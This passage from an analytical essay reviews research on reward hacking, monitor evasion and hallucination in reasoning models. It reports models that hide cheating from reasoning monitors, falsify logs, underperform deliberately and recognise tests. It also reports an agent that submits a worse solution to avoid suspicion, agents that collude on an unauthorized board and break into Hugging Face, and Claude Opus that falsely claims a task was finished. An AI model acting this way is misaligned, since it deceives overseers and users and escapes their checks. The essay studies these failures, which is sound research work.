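Baker and colleagues' experiment supports this concern. They used one model to read another's reasoning and flag reward hacking, which worked well until they made the flags part of the training reward. According to Vaid, agents under strong optimization then kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent in their reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which penalizing only final actions had a similar effect, and the hidden cheating carried over to new tasks.

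Lambert's proposed penalty for invented tool use is less exposed to this problem because it relies on the sandbox's log, which completely records the model's tool use. Reward hacking has no comparable record, so someone has to spot the tricks, and the most successful ones are hard to spot.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3 itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late capability checkpoint with the released model on several tests.

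| Test and measure | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log test: reasons about oversight | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log test: falsifies the log | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Exam test: reasons about oversight | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Exam test: underperforms on purpose | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task: reasons about oversight | 62.1% | 58.3% |

In the log test, honest records get the agent into trouble. In the exam test, the model learns that a high score will have bad consequences for it, such as being kept from release. The log test result looks like a great success for safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its bad ones. Deliberate failure on the exam became more common.

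*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows the same uncertainty in a simpler case. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while stray text hints that another kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. When warned that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff and followed the hint anyway. In the comments, one reader argues that safety training probably reduced this behaviour mostly for the right reasons. A researcher on the project replies that the released o3 still reward hacks, and that it behaves better partly because it recognizes tests.

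Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against penalties that rely on an imperfect detector. It does not show that every reduction in cheating is fake, and a developer can test whether a reduction is real by keeping some detection methods out of training. But the evidence gives little reason to share Lambert's confidence that a later version would simply fix the problem.

### Cheating in later models

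Models continued to cheat after o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. Højmark and colleagues cite a later example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then tried to hide this by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

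The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, and about 700 later joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

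The agents already had a way to get the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they went on to look for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. Expecting a penalty led them to disguise what they did, as Mowshowitz had feared, though they got that expectation from a paper about the test and not necessarily from penalties in training. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

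METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But Lambert's "just inefficiencies and confusion" was badly wrong about what this behaviour could lead to, since within fifteen months an effort to beat a scorer had turned into an attack on another company.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without further training. In Vaid's experiments, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

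The cheating also carried over to new problems, but not reliably. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 percent. The models' weights never changed, so testing an agent alone can miss behaviour that appears as soon as it joins a team.

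Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This shows that a highly capable model will not necessarily cheat when it can, although Vaid tested Opus 5.5 on only one kind of task. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

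## o3 answers more questions and gets more of them wrong

Lambert mentions o3's higher hallucination rate only briefly in his essay. The measurement comes from the system card OpenAI published with the model, in which it compares o3 with o1 on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA has questions about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand questions on many subjects. OpenAI reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each set.

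The table treats both figures as shares of all questions and counts the rest as questions the model declined. OpenAI loosely describes both tests as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If the figures covered only attempted answers, right and wrong answers would add up to 100 percent, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63. OpenAI's later post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also divides SimpleQA results into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions that total 100 percent.

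| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered about 92 percent of the questions and o1 about 63 percent. Correct answers account for 12 of the extra 29 percentage points, and wrong answers for the other 17. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

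o3 got more questions right than o1 on both tests, so the figures do not show that it has less knowledge. A model that starts answering questions it used to skip will usually have lower confidence in those answers, so its error rate rises even if its knowledge stays the same. However, the 12 and 17 points are net changes, and o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 got right. Comparing the two models' knowledge would require making o1 guess whenever it would otherwise skip a question, and OpenAI reports no such test.

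Results for o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, suggest that knowledge doesn't determine how often a model answers. It answered 84 percent of the questions on PersonQA, far more than o1 did, but got only 36 percent of all the questions right. On SimpleQA it answered nearly every question and was wrong 79 percent of the time.

PersonQA is OpenAI's own test. When the card came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about the test. He wasn't sure that the rise from 16 to 33 percent deserved dozens of headlines.

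### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and none by declining, so it should always answer, however small *p* is.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points. Answering is then worth, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than c/(1 + c). If *c* is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If *c* is 3, the threshold is 75 percent.

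Applied to OpenAI's figures, the penalty also changes which model looks better.

| Points per 100 questions | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 26 | −40 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 3 | −85 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | −2 | −104 |

On PersonQA, o3 scores lower than o1 if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points. At that penalty, answers must be right 41 percent of the time to break even, which is how often o3's extra answers were right. So whether o3 got worse at the real goal depends on how much a false statement harms the user. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't say by how much.

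In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why hallucination persists. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but no pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday, so the model can only memorize it. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear just once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer such questions, but the benchmarks that developers compete on reward it for answering. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains some falsehoods.

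This argument is mostly about how developers choose between models, and OpenAI accepts in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In RLVR, however, the reward changes the model itself. If the check rewards only right answers, the model never gets a reward for "I don't know" but sometimes gets one for a guess, so training makes guessing more likely.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) applies the same reasoning to Yin and colleagues' finding that training a model on mathematics alone made it invent more tool use. Ravikumar suggests that the training taught the model always to produce an answer, and that it kept doing so when a user asked for a tool it did not have. Ravikumar did not test this.

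### Does reasoning training reduce "I don't know"?

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this directly. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With every problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. After training, all four models declined less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

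These results, like those from Yin and colleagues, show that training made a model worse at something it could partly do, which the comparison between o1 and o3 cannot show.

The team then replaced 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems and 99 percent of the unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on one set of ordinary school problems was 85 percent, compared with 90 percent under the standard training. Two of the other models recovered similarly. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training.

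This is encouraging, but a careful reader can see that a problem with a missing number has no answer. PersonQA questions are different because they do have answers, and the model has to estimate whether it can recall them correctly. Song and colleagues did not test whether their models declined the right questions of this kind.

Other studies compare finished models. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, report that reasoning training made models 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer when they should, even in mathematics and science. Ravikumar points out that this average rests on two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs and finds that the gap between answering well and abstaining well is wider in the reasoning versions. According to *Answering the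 Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. If so, their failure to abstain comes more from learned behavior than from an inability to tell the two apart. *Abstain-R1* (2026) supports this, since training that explicitly rewarded abstention helped more than making the model bigger.

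OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know. o1 also declined more than a third of PersonQA questions, so reasoning training does not have to produce a model that guesses. If guessing explains o3's results, something must have changed between o1 and o3. The much larger amount of reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could also have reduced the reward for declining, and it has not published enough to tell.

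### Softer graders and invented support

Lambert soon preferred another explanation. The day after his essay appeared, he wrote that o3's "weird hallucinations" were "downstream of softer verification functions", and that he should have worked this out while writing the essay. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. The *Interconnects* essay now includes the same guess, which Lambert probably added later.

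Suppose a user asks where to get breakfast. There is no answer key, so the developer has another language model score the replies. The model being trained writes in one attempt that a certain café probably serves oatmeal, and in another that the staff confirmed this by phone. The second reply looks better supported, and a grader with no record of phone calls may give it a higher score. Training then makes such claims more likely. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the invented support raises the score on average.

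Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language-model graders, which the researchers warn may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. In the closest training experiment, by Baker and colleagues, agents learned to get past a language-model monitor. But that monitor was looking for cheating in the agents' reasoning, so the experiment does not show that grading answers for quality teaches a model to invent sources.

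OpenAI has not confirmed that soft verifiers caused o3's hallucinations. In the system card, OpenAI says only that understanding the cause needs more research.

The explanation appeals mainly because of what users reported. In accounts Mowshowitz collected, the researcher Davidad was looking for oatmeal when o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm invented details about a Blue Bottle café. Peter Wildeford noticed three clear fabrications in about ten hours of use, including a line in a draft email saying he had done something he had neither done nor discussed. Albert Didriksen, an alternate candidate for a Fulbright scholarship, asked about the chances of promotion. o3 put them at about a third and cited sources that included private chats and in-person question sessions.

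These are anecdotes, and people share the strangest ones, so they are weak evidence of how often o3 did this. Just after Mowshowitz wrote that o3 didn't seem to lie to him, it made up details about summer camps.

The guessing explanation and the soft-verifier explanation predict different errors. If o3 had mainly learned to guess, it would give wrong answers where o1 declined, even if all its training used exact checks, and rewarding "I don't know" should reduce the errors. If it had learned to satisfy a soft verifier, it would also invent sources and claim to have run checks it hadn't, especially on tasks with no answer key. Rewarding "I don't know" on factual questions would do little to reduce these fabrications.

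The PersonQA and SimpleQA results fit the first prediction but hardly test the second, because these benchmarks grade only the answer, not the support for it. The claimed phone calls fit the second better, because a model can guess that a café serves oatmeal without claiming to have called.

Still, invented actions do not require a soft verifier. Yin and colleagues produced more of them by training on mathematics problems, and Transluce found them in o1 and o3-mini. Both explanations could also be true of o3, since a model that rarely declines to answer will more often need support it doesn't have. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one against an answer key and one against a language-model judge, and then count the invented sources. For now, experiments support the guessing explanation, and it accounts well for OpenAI's figures. The role of soft verifiers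 in o3 is still a plausible conjecture.

### Hallucination and overselling in later models

OpenAI has since reduced guessing in at least one small model. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent of questions correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 percent. The corresponding figures for o4-mini were 24, 75 and 1 percent. The newer model made about a third as many errors but had slightly lower accuracy, so targeting accuracy alone would favor the model that makes more errors.

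The larger GPT-5 improved less. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA. GPT-5's scores imply that it answered 49 percent of the questions correctly and 44 percent incorrectly, close to o3's 49 and 51 percent, although the test conditions may have differed.

With a penalty of 1 point for each error, GPT-5 scored 5 points per 100 questions. It scored 18 when the researchers stated the scoring in the question, so it could judge its own uncertainty better than its default answers suggested. They also tried a safeguard: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the scoring wasn't stated, this cut GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would discourage a developer who looks only at accuracy. When the penalty was stated, the safeguard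 raised the score from 18 to 30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

A related problem arises on long tasks, where the model reports on its own work. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left hard tasks unfinished, claimed success and played down problems. In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. Opus wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new ones. In its report, it called this an "additive approach". When the author asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it admitted it had not.

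The author attributes the problems to poor incentives when reinforcement learning uses tasks that are hard to check, which is close to Lambert's second explanation. This is also conjecture, based mostly on one person's experience with unusually difficult, long-running work, which the author says makes the problems more common. The post does give practical evidence that language-model judges can be misled. AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading report even when the author had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed.

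The author saw about a 70 percent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to check the work. They had seen much more cheating on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, and were somewhat sceptical that commercial pressure alone would fix the harder-to-measure forms.
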